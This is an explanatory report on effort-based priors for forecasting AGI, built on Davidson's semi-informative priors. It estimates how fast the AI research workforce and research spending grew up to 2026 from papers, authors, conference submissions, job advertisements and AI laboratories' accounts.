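# Growth of the AI research workforce and the chance of AGI per doubling of research effort, to 2040

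## What an effort-based forecast of AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human. AGI could be a single program or a collection of narrower ones working together.

An effort-based forecast of AGI uses the amount of AI research done so far, and the fact that none of it has produced AGI, to estimate the chance that further research will. It uses much less information than most AGI forecasts, which start from what current systems can do, what they still lack, and how fast that gap is closing. The natural unit is a doubling of all the AI research ever done. A forecast for 2030, 2035 or 2040 then depends on how many doublings happen before each date, and therefore on how fast the number of AI researchers grows.

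### The isolated forecaster

The method and the definition of AGI above come from Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. The report was written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how soon such AI might come. Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, from which most people date AI as a field. Once a year this person receives a message giving the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researcher-years (one researcher-year is one year of work by one AI researcher), and confirming that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI by some later year.

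The answer is a prior, meaning the probability someone assigns before looking at a given body of evidence, which here is everything about how AI systems work and how close they are to AGI. The isolated forecaster has already used one piece of evidence, the run of failures, but the answer is still called a prior because so much other evidence remains to be added. It is also an example of the outside view, a term Davidson borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for judging a project by how long comparable projects have taken and ignoring its own plans and progress reports.

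One reason to set aside the best evidence is that people who use it disagree by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work, a different milestone, is 2045. A prior can't settle that dispute, but it gives a starting point that doesn't depend on who is right about the technology. Davidson offers the resulting probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, which the isolated forecaster could revise with whatever they learned on coming out.

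### Laplace's rule and its trouble with first attempts

The simplest prior of this kind is the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. It applies to a series of trials in which something either happens or doesn't, with the same unknown chance each time. The rule starts by treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials with the same outcome, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will have that outcome too. Someone who has watched the sun rise on three mornings, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance of a fourth sunrise at 4/5.

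In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), Laplace used five thousand years of recorded sunrises to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. His rule is for people who, like the isolated forecaster, don't know the mechanism.

To apply the rule to AGI, we can treat each year of AI research as a trial and AGI as success. From 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 failures, so under the rule, the chance of AGI in the following year is 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

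This is too high because the rule starts from too optimistic an estimate. Before any trial has taken place it gives a probability of 1/2, which implies that in 1956 the Dartmouth researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Few ambitious research programmes have odds that good. Seeing 64 failures lowers the forecaster's estimate, but it stays higher than it would have been with a sensible starting point. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes this point for unprecedented events in general.

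The same fault also makes the forecast depend on the length of a trial. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 91%. It rises to 99% with one-month trials and drops to 83% with two-year trials, though nothing about AI research has changed. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) also found fault with the naive use of the rule and proposed a modified version in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*.

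When Davidson posted a summary of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021) online, Nuño Sempere replied with a defence of Laplace's rule. He pointed out that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were themselves wildly optimistic, and argued that the choice between days and years stops mattering after a few decades. He also argued that lowering the starting chance because AGI is "highly ambitious" might count the same evidence twice, since people know that AGI is hard partly because 65 years of work hadn't produced it.

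That last objection is a good one, and Davidson partly accepted it. He said that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but that hindsight may have pulled his range of starting chances down too far. He did not change his view of the 50% itself, and his best argument there uses a mixture of views. Suppose someone in 1956 had put 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The rule made 64 failures in a row very unlikely, so by 2020 the weight on "impossible" would have risen above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have fallen below 2%. If Laplace's 1/2 is replaced with 1/100, the same mixture gives 6.3%. Anyone who initially split their weight between Laplace's rule and a more cautious one should by now give Laplace's rule almost no weight.

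### Four settings

Davidson keeps the basic structure of Laplace's rule, a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, but turns its implicit assumptions into four adjustable parameters.

The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. For a trial of one year, Davidson settled on 1/300 and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. He based this on how long other research fields took to reach ambitious goals, how often technologies transform work and society, and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. He thought each comparison was weak on its own. The weakness matters because this setting affects the forecast more than any other. Across his range, the chance of AGI by 2036 runs from 1.5% to 8.9%.

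When the first-trial probability is low, failures also reduce the estimate less. A traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country should now estimate a 1/12 chance of rain per day if she began with 1/2. If she began with 1/50, she should only move to 1/60, because ten dry days are no surprise.

The more virtual successes a forecast assumes, the more slowly failures lower its estimate. The name comes from reading Laplace's formula as the fraction of successes in a record that includes two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, along with the real ones. A first-trial probability of 1/300 corresponds to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only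 to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

The start date is the year from which failures count. Davidson's main choice is 1956. One alternative is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain. If each calendar year is a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the later date raises the probability of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

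The first-trial probability is 1/N, n is the number of failures so far, and v is the number of virtual successes. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(N + n/v). When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The same formula with N = 2 gives Laplace's 20%.

The last setting is the definition of a trial, and it is the one that makes a forecast effort-based.

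### Years or effort

An effort-based prior gives each equal percentage increase in cumulative effort the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Cumulative effort is the total number of researcher-years spent on AI up to a given date. A calendar-year prior instead counts each year of AI research as one trial, so it treats 1957 and 2020 as equally good attempts at AGI, although the Dartmouth proposal was for ten people over two months and the field was vastly larger sixty years later. Davidson treats each 1% increase in cumulative effort as one trial. About seventy such increases make a doubling, so every doubling also has the same unknown chance. The size of the increase hardly matters as long as it is small and the first-trial probability shrinks with it. This family of priors therefore avoids a problem with Laplace's rule, which gives different forecasts depending on whether a trial is a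 month or a year.

The forecast counts each percentage increase in research effort as a trial, rather than each researcher-year, because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI takes. Davidson found that if every researcher-year has the same chance of producing AGI, nearly all of the probability falls within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, which a field growing exponentially covers in about twenty years. An isolated forecaster can't justify that much confidence. Research also tends to have diminishing returns, so the millionth researcher-year contributes less than the thousandth.

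A model of research by the economist Charles Jones leads to the same place. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. The model says

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ measures how far earlier progress speeds up or slows down later work. If φ is below 1, as the record of twentieth-century research suggests, then in the long run A grows as a power of cumulative effort, and each 1% more effort raises A by the same percentage as the last 1% did. One assumption remains, that each 1% rise in A is equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI. Davidson says plainly that this is a substantive claim; one could give equal chances to equal absolute steps in A instead.

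If research effort is measured in percentage increases, the first researcher-year counts as an infinite increase. Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that people had done a small amount of relevant research before 1956.

Each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as many researcher-years as the last. Suppose a field has accumulated 100,000 researcher-years and employs 10,000 people. If the headcount stays constant, the next doubling takes ten years and the one after it twenty. If the headcount grows by 10% a year, cumulative effort also grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years for as long as that growth lasts. Under steady growth, then, an effort-based prior behaves like a calendar-year prior with time rescaled. The scale depends on how fast a typical research field is assumed to grow, and Davidson's main estimate, 4.3% a year, strongly affects the chance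 per doubling.

### The 2021 results

With a start date of 1956, one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year, Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from the calendar-year prior. The effort-based prior gave 8%. (His overall estimate was also about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, but that is a coincidence: it averages several priors, including one based on computing power and some weight on AGI being impossible.)

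So changing what counts as a trial doubled the answer. It isn't obvious that it should. A fast-growing field will have more trials in the coming years, but it also had more in past years, and all of those failed. The extra failures might cancel out the extra chances.

Both figures are out of date. Davidson published them in March 2021, using data that ended in 2020 or earlier, and they are conditional on no AGI by the end of 2020. The 8% also assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036, a rate he took from counts of published papers because he could find no direct data on the number of researchers. A forecast made at the end of 2026 can take into account six more years of research growth without AGI. Even in 2021, Davidson thought the near-term probabilities were too high, since the best AI systems of the time fell far short of AGI and the method doesn't account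 for that.

Redoing the calculation from the end of 2026 takes six steps. The first three are measurement and projection. The fourth is mostly judgement.

1. Measure how fast the number of AI researchers has grown.
2. Project that growth to 2040.
3. Add up the researcher-years and count the doublings of cumulative effort by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2040.
4. Set the chance of AGI per doubling, allowing for the failures since 1956.
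5. Compute the probability of AGI by each date.
6. Compare it with what the calendar-year prior gives for the same dates.

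## Measuring how fast the number of AI researchers has grown

Nobody publishes a yearly count of the world's AI researchers, so forecasters estimate the workforce's growth from proxies. These are counts of things that should rise with the number of researchers, such as papers, authors, conference submissions and job profiles.

A proxy can greatly misstate the size of the AI research workforce and still measure its growth accurately. If one AI researcher in three publishes in a typical year, a count of authors includes only a third of the workforce, but it grows at the same rate as the workforce as long as that fraction stays constant. A proxy misstates growth when its ratio to the workforce changes. For example, if AI writing tools had doubled the number of papers per researcher between 2020 and 2026, a count of papers would overstate the workforce's growth by at least 12 percentage points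 a year, which is more than some estimates of the growth itself.

### The evidence in 2021

Davidson took the figure of 11% a year from the 2019 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI. That edition reported that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over the previous twenty years.

His other sources gave widely different growth rates. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. According to the OECD, AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten of those years. That is a seventh of the rate for conference attendance over nearly the same period. In an unpublished article on Laplace's rule, Ord put the growth in the number of researchers between 3% and 12%.

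Davidson also worked backwards from two headcounts. The first was 22,400 researchers publishing in 2019, 19% more than in 2018. If the field had ten researchers in 1956, it grew by an average of 13% a year. The second was a figure of 200,000 researchers in 2017 from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which implies 17% a year from the same start. Both growth rates depend on a guess about 1956. If the field started with a hundred researchers instead of ten, they drop to about 9% and 13%. They are also averages over six decades, while a forecaster needs the recent rate.

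The forecast is less sensitive to the growth rate of researchers than one might expect, because faster past growth also means more failed attempts to develop AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2% if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, 7.9% at 11% and 11% at 21%.

### Papers

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, an average growth rate of 8.8% a year. In 2024, the latest year with data, the number rose by only 6.3%.

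These figures cover English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. A program classifies each paper as AI or not from its title, abstract and other metadata. The count depends on how broadly AI is defined, because many computer science papers now use some machine learning. AI made up 40.9% of the computer science publications in OpenAlex in 2024. If software and networking researchers have started adding neural networks to otherwise ordinary papers, the count of AI papers rises even if nobody new has taken up AI research. The index has used OpenAlex only since 2025, so part of the slowdown from 11.4% may come from the change of database.

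Paper counts also have an opposite bias, because they miss researchers who leave a university to continue their research at a company that doesn't publish. Companies do much of the most important AI research and have become more secretive about it. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11%, but industry released over 90% of the AI models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025. Among the hundred most-cited AI papers of each year, the number that companies produced without university co-authors fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

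Leading conferences show much faster growth. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five of them published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. This is growth of 26% a year, or slightly less after adjusting for the one that did not meet in 2014. But the shares that Stanford HAI reports imply that AI papers at all conferences rose only from about 37,000 in 2013 to 62,000 in 2024, or under 5% a year. Some recent papers don't have their conference recorded yet, but that can't explain a gap of this size. The leading conferences grew mostly by taking a larger share of the papers.

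Growth at the top of the field looks more ordinary over a longer period. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted about fifty times as many papers in 2024 as in 1987. That is growth of 11% a year, which happens to match Davidson's figure. The number of authors per accepted paper roughly tripled over the same period, so the number of names on NeurIPS papers grew by 14% or 15% a year. Some of the extra names come from larger collaborations, and others from looser conventions about who counts as an author.

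### Authors

Counting distinct authors gets closer to counting people. The best recent data come from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026). *Behind the Paper Explosion* tracks computer science authors from 2010 to 2025. It draws on arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, and DBLP, a database of formally published computer science. It matches names across records so that a person whose name is spelled two ways counts once.

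The number of people who wrote or co-wrote at least one computer science paper on arXiv grew from 155,620 in 2021 to 308,583 in 2025, an average of 18.7% a year.

The same data show how much AI writing tools might have inflated the count of papers. If a paper with four authors gives each of them a quarter of the credit, then the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average credit per author:

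P = A · Q

where P is papers, A is authors and Q is papers per author. Any growth in P has to come from A or from Q. If AI tools had simply let the same people write more papers, Q would have risen. Li and colleagues found that it barely moved, and that growth in the number of authors accounts for 98.9% of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025.

This is only partly reassuring about AI-written papers. The 68,081 people who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their average output by 41%, from 0.70 papers a year to 0.99. Q stayed flat because many newcomers, averaging a third of a paper each, lowered the overall average. The established authors' extra output accounts for about a quarter of the rise in papers between the two years. AI tools may explain some of that extra output, and some presumably comes from doctoral students becoming professors. AI tools may also have helped some newcomers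 produce a first paper, which would have inflated the count of authors too, and splitting P into A and Q would not reveal this.

There are two better reasons to distrust the 18.7%. First, many of the newcomers weren't new to research. About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published something elsewhere. Some were computer scientists who had only just started posting preprints, and others came from medicine or engineering. Second, teams grew from 2.6 authors per paper in 2010–2012 to 4.8 in 2023–2025, so more people become authors by contributing a small part of a paper.

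We can roughly correct for small contributions. Li and colleagues report that the share of authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper rose by about 7.5 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. In 2025, nine in ten people in this group had only one paper, which had at least five authors. If we exclude the group from both years, the number of remaining authors grew by between 14% and 16% a year.

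The switch to preprints is harder to correct for. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv rose twelvefold, while the number of formally published ones in DBLP only doubled. The share of DBLP's active authors who also had a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points. The number of authors in DBLP grew by only 6.5% to 7% a year from 2010–2012 to the early 2020s, but DBLP covers all of computer science, and AI has been growing faster than the rest. Eight AI-related categories supplied 70% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv.

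On arXiv, the number of AI authors grew by about 34% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and the number of computer science authors by 23%. If AI outgrew computer science by the same ratio in formal publications, the number of formally published AI authors grew by about 17% a year. This estimate is too high if posting preprints spread faster in AI than elsewhere in computer science.

The 8.8% annual growth in AI publications gives another estimate. Credit per author in AI fell by 9.5% over thirteen years, as teams grew faster than the number of papers each person appeared on. The number of authors must therefore have grown slightly faster than the number of papers, at just under 10% a year. This assumes that credit per author fell at the same rate for AI publications in OpenAlex as it did for those on arXiv.

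### Conference submissions and attendance

Submissions are the only one of these measures that already reaches 2026, but they are also the most misleading. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), the number of papers submitted to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, an average growth of 27% a year. The 2025 total was 21,575. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 15,671, so growth rose from 20% a year between 2021 and 2024 to 38% in 2025 and 42% in 2026.

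ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has grown even faster. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports 1,565 reviewed submissions for 2019 and 19,474 for 2026, an increase of 43% a year. Arbuzov and colleagues expect more than 60,000 for the 2027 conference, which took submissions in 2026. That would be more than triple the total for the 2026 conference, though the number of AI researchers in the world did not triple in a year.

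The growth in conference submissions partly reflects changes in where people send their papers. In Li and colleagues' data, ICLR received 24 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2017, from 25 times as many authors. So at least until 2025, the increase came from additional authors, but many of them were already doing AI research and had previously submitted it elsewhere or not at all. Researchers also resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, so the same work can be counted in several conferences' totals.

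AI-written papers are the obvious explanation to consider for the most recent jump in submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues note that the journal *Science* ties the surge to AI, and conferences have begun to cap the number of papers per author. ICLR's new limit is 20, and fewer than 0.2% of its authors had submitted more than that in the previous round, so a few people submitting many machine-made papers can't be the main cause. The main cause could be a large number of people each submitting one or two more papers than they used to, but the author data needed to settle this stop in 2025. The 2026 and 2027 submission figures therefore deserve almost no weight as evidence about headcount.

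The figures also depend on what the organisers count. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions but only 13,763 papers that reached a decision, and either 18,054 or 21,674 reviewers, depending on the official document used. Comparing a broad count for one year with a narrow count for another can show growth or decline that never happened.

Reviewer counts measure people rather than papers, but they also depend on conference rules. ICLR's list of reviewers doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 8,950 to 18,325, because the conference began requiring an author of every submission to register as a reviewer. The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rose by 32% at ICLR in the same year and by 19% at NeurIPS. Organisers recruit area chairs to handle the papers they expect, so the number of area chairs follows the number of submissions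 with a lag.

ICML, one of the big machine-learning conferences, received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 different authors in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). So at least 76,000 people took some part in AI research within about a year, and the total must be much higher because many researchers did not submit to ICML.

Conference attendance is no longer much use for measuring growth in the number of AI researchers. The 16 conferences that Stanford HAI follows drew 101,120 people in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, but these totals include people who watched online. ICML's attendance rose sharply when it was held online in 2021, because logging in is far cheaper than a flight and a hotel. Our World in Data, which republishes the series in *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), warns that online and hybrid formats make the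 years hard to compare. A growth rate from 2020 to 2025 would mostly reflect two changes in conference format. The last usable rate is the 21% a year for 2011 to 2018, and even that reflects how fashionable AI conferences were as well as how many people did AI research.

### Developers, inventors and computer scientists

Labour statistics could in principle include the researchers who never publish. The difficulty is to decide which workers to count.

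Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) tried to count the people in the United States who build AI systems, as opposed to those who use them at work. They wrote *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Experts first labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand, according to whether the job needed technical AI skills and contributed directly to building an AI system. The team then wrote more than 60 rules to label another 50,000 advertisements automatically, and trained a classifier on the result. On a small test set, 86% of the advertisements that the classifier labelled as AI development were labelled correctly, and it found 96% of the actual AI development advertisements.

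Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of workers from job advertisements by assuming that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs in an occupation as of advertised ones. For example, if half the advertisements for data scientists involved building AI, they would count half of all employed data scientists as AI developers. Their total across occupations was about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, or 0.3% of the US workforce.

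The assumption behind that step is probably too generous. In a growing specialty, new openings should lean towards AI more than existing jobs do, so AI's share of advertisements would overstate its share of workers. The estimate also has no counterpart for an earlier year, so it can't give a growth rate. The number of advertisements, 331,445 in 2025, measures hiring, which can rise or fall sharply while the workforce hardly changes. For example, AI's share of US job advertisements fell in 2023 and has risen again since 2024.

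More important for an effort-based forecast, most AI developers are not researchers. The definition includes people who deploy and scale existing models, people who write the software around them, and project managers. The most common occupations are data scientist and data engineer. An engineer who keeps a bank's fraud-detection model running, for example, isn't trying to find out how to make AI more capable.

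Stanford HAI reports a narrower count from the company Zeki, which includes people with visible AI output such as research, datasets or new models. Zeki found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, fewer than half of CSET's total, and about 523,000 across 21 countries, not including China. Even this is a loose definition of a researcher. Counts vary enormously with the definition used. CSET's previous method, which counted whole occupations, would give the United States nearly 28 million AI workers. Comparing an old narrow estimate with a new broad one could therefore greatly overstate growth.

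Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, avoid changing definitions by using one census category throughout. They wanted to explain the output of AI research with a standard economic formula:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Here Y is output, such as papers or benchmark performance, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. They used the number of Americans working as computer systems analysts and computer scientists from 1970 to 2022 for L. They admit that this category is much broader than AI research, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as AI researchers remain a fixed proportion of it, because A absorbs any constant factor. By their measure, growth in the number of researchers has slowed substantially since 2000.

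The proportion of computer scientists who work on AI has almost certainly risen rather than stayed fixed, since AI has grown from a modest part of computer science to about two fifths of its publications. Douglas and Verstyuk doubt the matching assumption for computing power, because the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Their series is good evidence that computer science as a whole has grown more slowly since 2000, but it probably understates the growth of AI research by a wide margin. With an exponent of 0.8 on L, an error of ten percentage points in the growth of researchers causes an error of about eight points in the predicted growth of output.

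### Frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI models. They deserve a separate estimate because someone might think only their research has a real chance of producing AGI.

None of the proxies above works for AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish less than they used to and do not regularly release counts of their research staff. The public figures are mostly for total headcount, which includes salespeople, lawyers and customer support. Both companies began selling to a mass market only after 2022, so their commercial staff have probably grown faster than their research staff. If so, growth in total headcount overstates growth in research staff.

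Measuring growth at today's leading laboratories also introduces selection bias, because the list includes companies that succeeded and omits those that shrank or closed. Anthropic, for example, did not exist in 2020, so its growth since then is infinite. A fairer comparison is between the leading laboratories of 2020 and those of 2026, even if the two groups contain different companies.

On that basis, the group has grown much faster than the field. OpenAI had at most a few hundred employees in 2020 and has several thousand now. Google already had a large AI research staff in 2020, which lowers the group's growth rate. Fivefold growth in the group's research staff over the six years would be 31% a year, and tenfold growth would be 47% a year.

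### Growth from 2020 to 2026

The growth rates in the table below follow from the counts given above.

| Proxy | Period | Growth per year | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science authors in DBLP (Li and colleagues) | 2010–2012 to early 2020s | 6.5–7% | Too low: covers all of computer science |
| AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | Misses unpublished company research; includes papers that only apply AI |
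| Computer science authors on arXiv (Li and colleagues) | 2021–2025 | 18.7% | Too high: spread of preprints, small contributions |
| Papers at five leading conferences (*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*) | 2014–2024 | 26% | Too high: these conferences gained share |
| NeurIPS submissions (Arbuzov and colleagues) | 2021–2026 | 27% | Too high: resubmission, AI-written papers |

For the whole field, a reasonable range is 10% to 20% growth a year, with a best guess of 14%. The low end comes from AI publications, which imply just under 10% a year when converted into authors. A much lower rate would mean that AI has grown barely faster than computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with AI's share of new papers. The middle estimates are 14% to 16% for arXiv authors, excluding the smallest contributors, and 17% for formally published AI authors. Both are probably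 a little high because of preprints, so the best guess is at their lower end. A rate above 20% would have to be based on conference submissions, which are not a good guide to the number of people.

The range is wide partly because there is little evidence for the last two years. The data on AI publications end in 2024, and the author counts end in 2025. The 6.3% rise in publications in 2024 could be an early sign of a slowdown or could reflect research moving into companies that don't publish. Davidson's 11% is near the bottom of the range. At 10% a year, the field would have 1.8 times as many researchers in 2026 as in 2020, and at 20%, three times as many.

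A fair guess is that headcount at frontier laboratories, a small group of companies, has grown by 30% to 50% a year, but no published series supports this figure. Many of the people these laboratories hired were already doing AI research at universities or other companies. Hiring them did not increase the number of AI researchers worldwide, so the laboratories' growth should not be added to the field's.

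## Measuring research spending and converting it into effort

Spending is the other measure of research effort. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish their spending, even if they won't say how many researchers they employ, and that spending includes researchers' computing as well as their pay. But spending has grown far faster than the number of researchers. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. That is growth of 146%, compared with a best guess of 14% a year for the number of AI researchers.

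An effort-based forecast is very sensitive to this choice. Cumulative effort eventually doubles about every five years at 14% annual growth, but it would double about every nine months at OpenAI's rate. Most of the gap comes from laboratories now buying much more computing per researcher, and some comes from higher pay.

### What the leading companies spend

OpenAI's research spending in 2025 included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which rents it computing. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. The remaining $8.59 billion has to cover researchers' pay and any computing from other suppliers. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, which would be nearly two thirds of that year's research budget. About a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased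 models.

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of that, three times as much as in 2024. These costs reached $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

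These totals include the cost of running models for customers, which isn't research. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 would be about $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for customers. The sum is within 10% of the figure in the prospectus, so the split is probably about right for that year. It may be badly out of date for 2026, since Anthropic's revenue has grown more than tenfold.

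Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish more detail when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their documents to separate spending on research computing from pay. The table compares them with Anthropic. Anthropic's pay figures for the first half of each year come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and its computing figures for the same periods come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

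| Company and period | Computing | Pay, all staff | Computing per $1 of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million (research only) | $48 million | $3.00 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million (research only) | $72 million | $2.50 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion (all uses) | $0.54 billion | $4.30 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion (all uses) | $3.15 billion | $2.80 |
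| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion (all uses) | $1.7 billion | $5.80 |

Anthropic's ratio fell by a third and then doubled within about a year, so no fixed correction would convert its total spending into an estimate of pay. Data from Google and Meta are even harder to use because each publishes a single company-wide figure for research and development.

Governments spend much less on AI research than companies do. US federal agencies outside defence have budgeted roughly $3 billion a year for it in the mid-2020s, about a sixth of what OpenAI alone spent on research in 2025. Much public money pays for university staff and doctoral students, so a dollar of it supports more researchers than a dollar spent at OpenAI. As companies account for a larger share of spending, the field's average spending per researcher rises.

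### Effective researchers

Economists have a standard way to turn research budgets into numbers of people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, wanted to know whether a given amount of research still produces as much progress as it once did. (Jones is the economist whose model of research supports counting effort in percentage increases.) They needed to compare research inputs across decades and industries, often with only spending data. So they divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers and called the result the effective number of researchers:

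E = S / w

Here S is research spending, w is the skilled wage and E is the effective number of researchers, meaning the number of scientists a budget could employ if all of it went on hiring them. The OECD points out that this isn't a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

Dividing spending by wages instead of consumer prices avoids counting general wage growth as extra research effort. Suppose a team of 100 researchers gets the same pay rises as every other skilled worker, and wages rise faster than prices. The team's price-adjusted budget grows every year, but its effective number of researchers stays at 100. The method also gives better-paid researchers more weight, as Bloom and colleagues intended, so someone who earns twice the skilled wage counts as two researchers.

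To see where the method goes wrong for AI, we can split spending into pay and everything else. Let L be the actual number of people, p their average pay and C the amount spent on computing. Then S = pL + C, and

E = L × (p/w) × (1 + C/(pL))

The effective number equals the actual number only if people earn the skilled wage and the whole budget goes to pay. E still grows at the same rate as L if p/w and C/(pL) stay constant, and faster than L if either ratio rises.

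Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a good example because its pay, computing and staff numbers are all public. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. This example assumes a skilled wage of a round $150,000 a year, or $37,500 a quarter.

- Pay and computing together came to $11.56 billion. Dividing by $37,500 gives 308,000 effective workers.
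- Pay alone came to $1.7 billion, which gives 45,000.
- Anthropic actually had about 5,300 employees.

The full conversion overstates the workforce by a factor of 58. Computing accounts for a factor of 6.8, and pay above the skilled wage for a factor of 8.6. A different choice of wage would change only the second factor.

This example covers the whole company, including its salespeople and the computers that answer customers' questions. Counting only the computing used for research would give a smaller factor. Epoch AI estimates that research used 60% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, which would reduce the factor from 6.8 to 4.5. The same calculation gives 4.0 for MiniMax and 3.5 for Z.ai. These factors are too low for research alone, because they are still measured against pay for all staff, which is more than the pay for researchers.

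### Higher pay for the same people

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each, and doubles their pay to keep them when a rival tries to hire them. Its pay bill doubles from $500 million to $1 billion, and its effective number of researchers also doubles, although the same people are doing the same work.

Something like this has happened at Anthropic. Its pay bill in the first half of 2026 was 5.9 times that of a year earlier, which the company attributed to headcount growth. But its staff grew only 5.6-fold over the 21 months from the end of 2024 to September 2026, from about 940 to 5,300. Headcount probably grew two- or threefold over the single year in question, so pay per employee must have roughly doubled. Stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase in the pay bill. The recorded cost of stock depends on what investors think the company is worth,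 and Sacra puts Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026.

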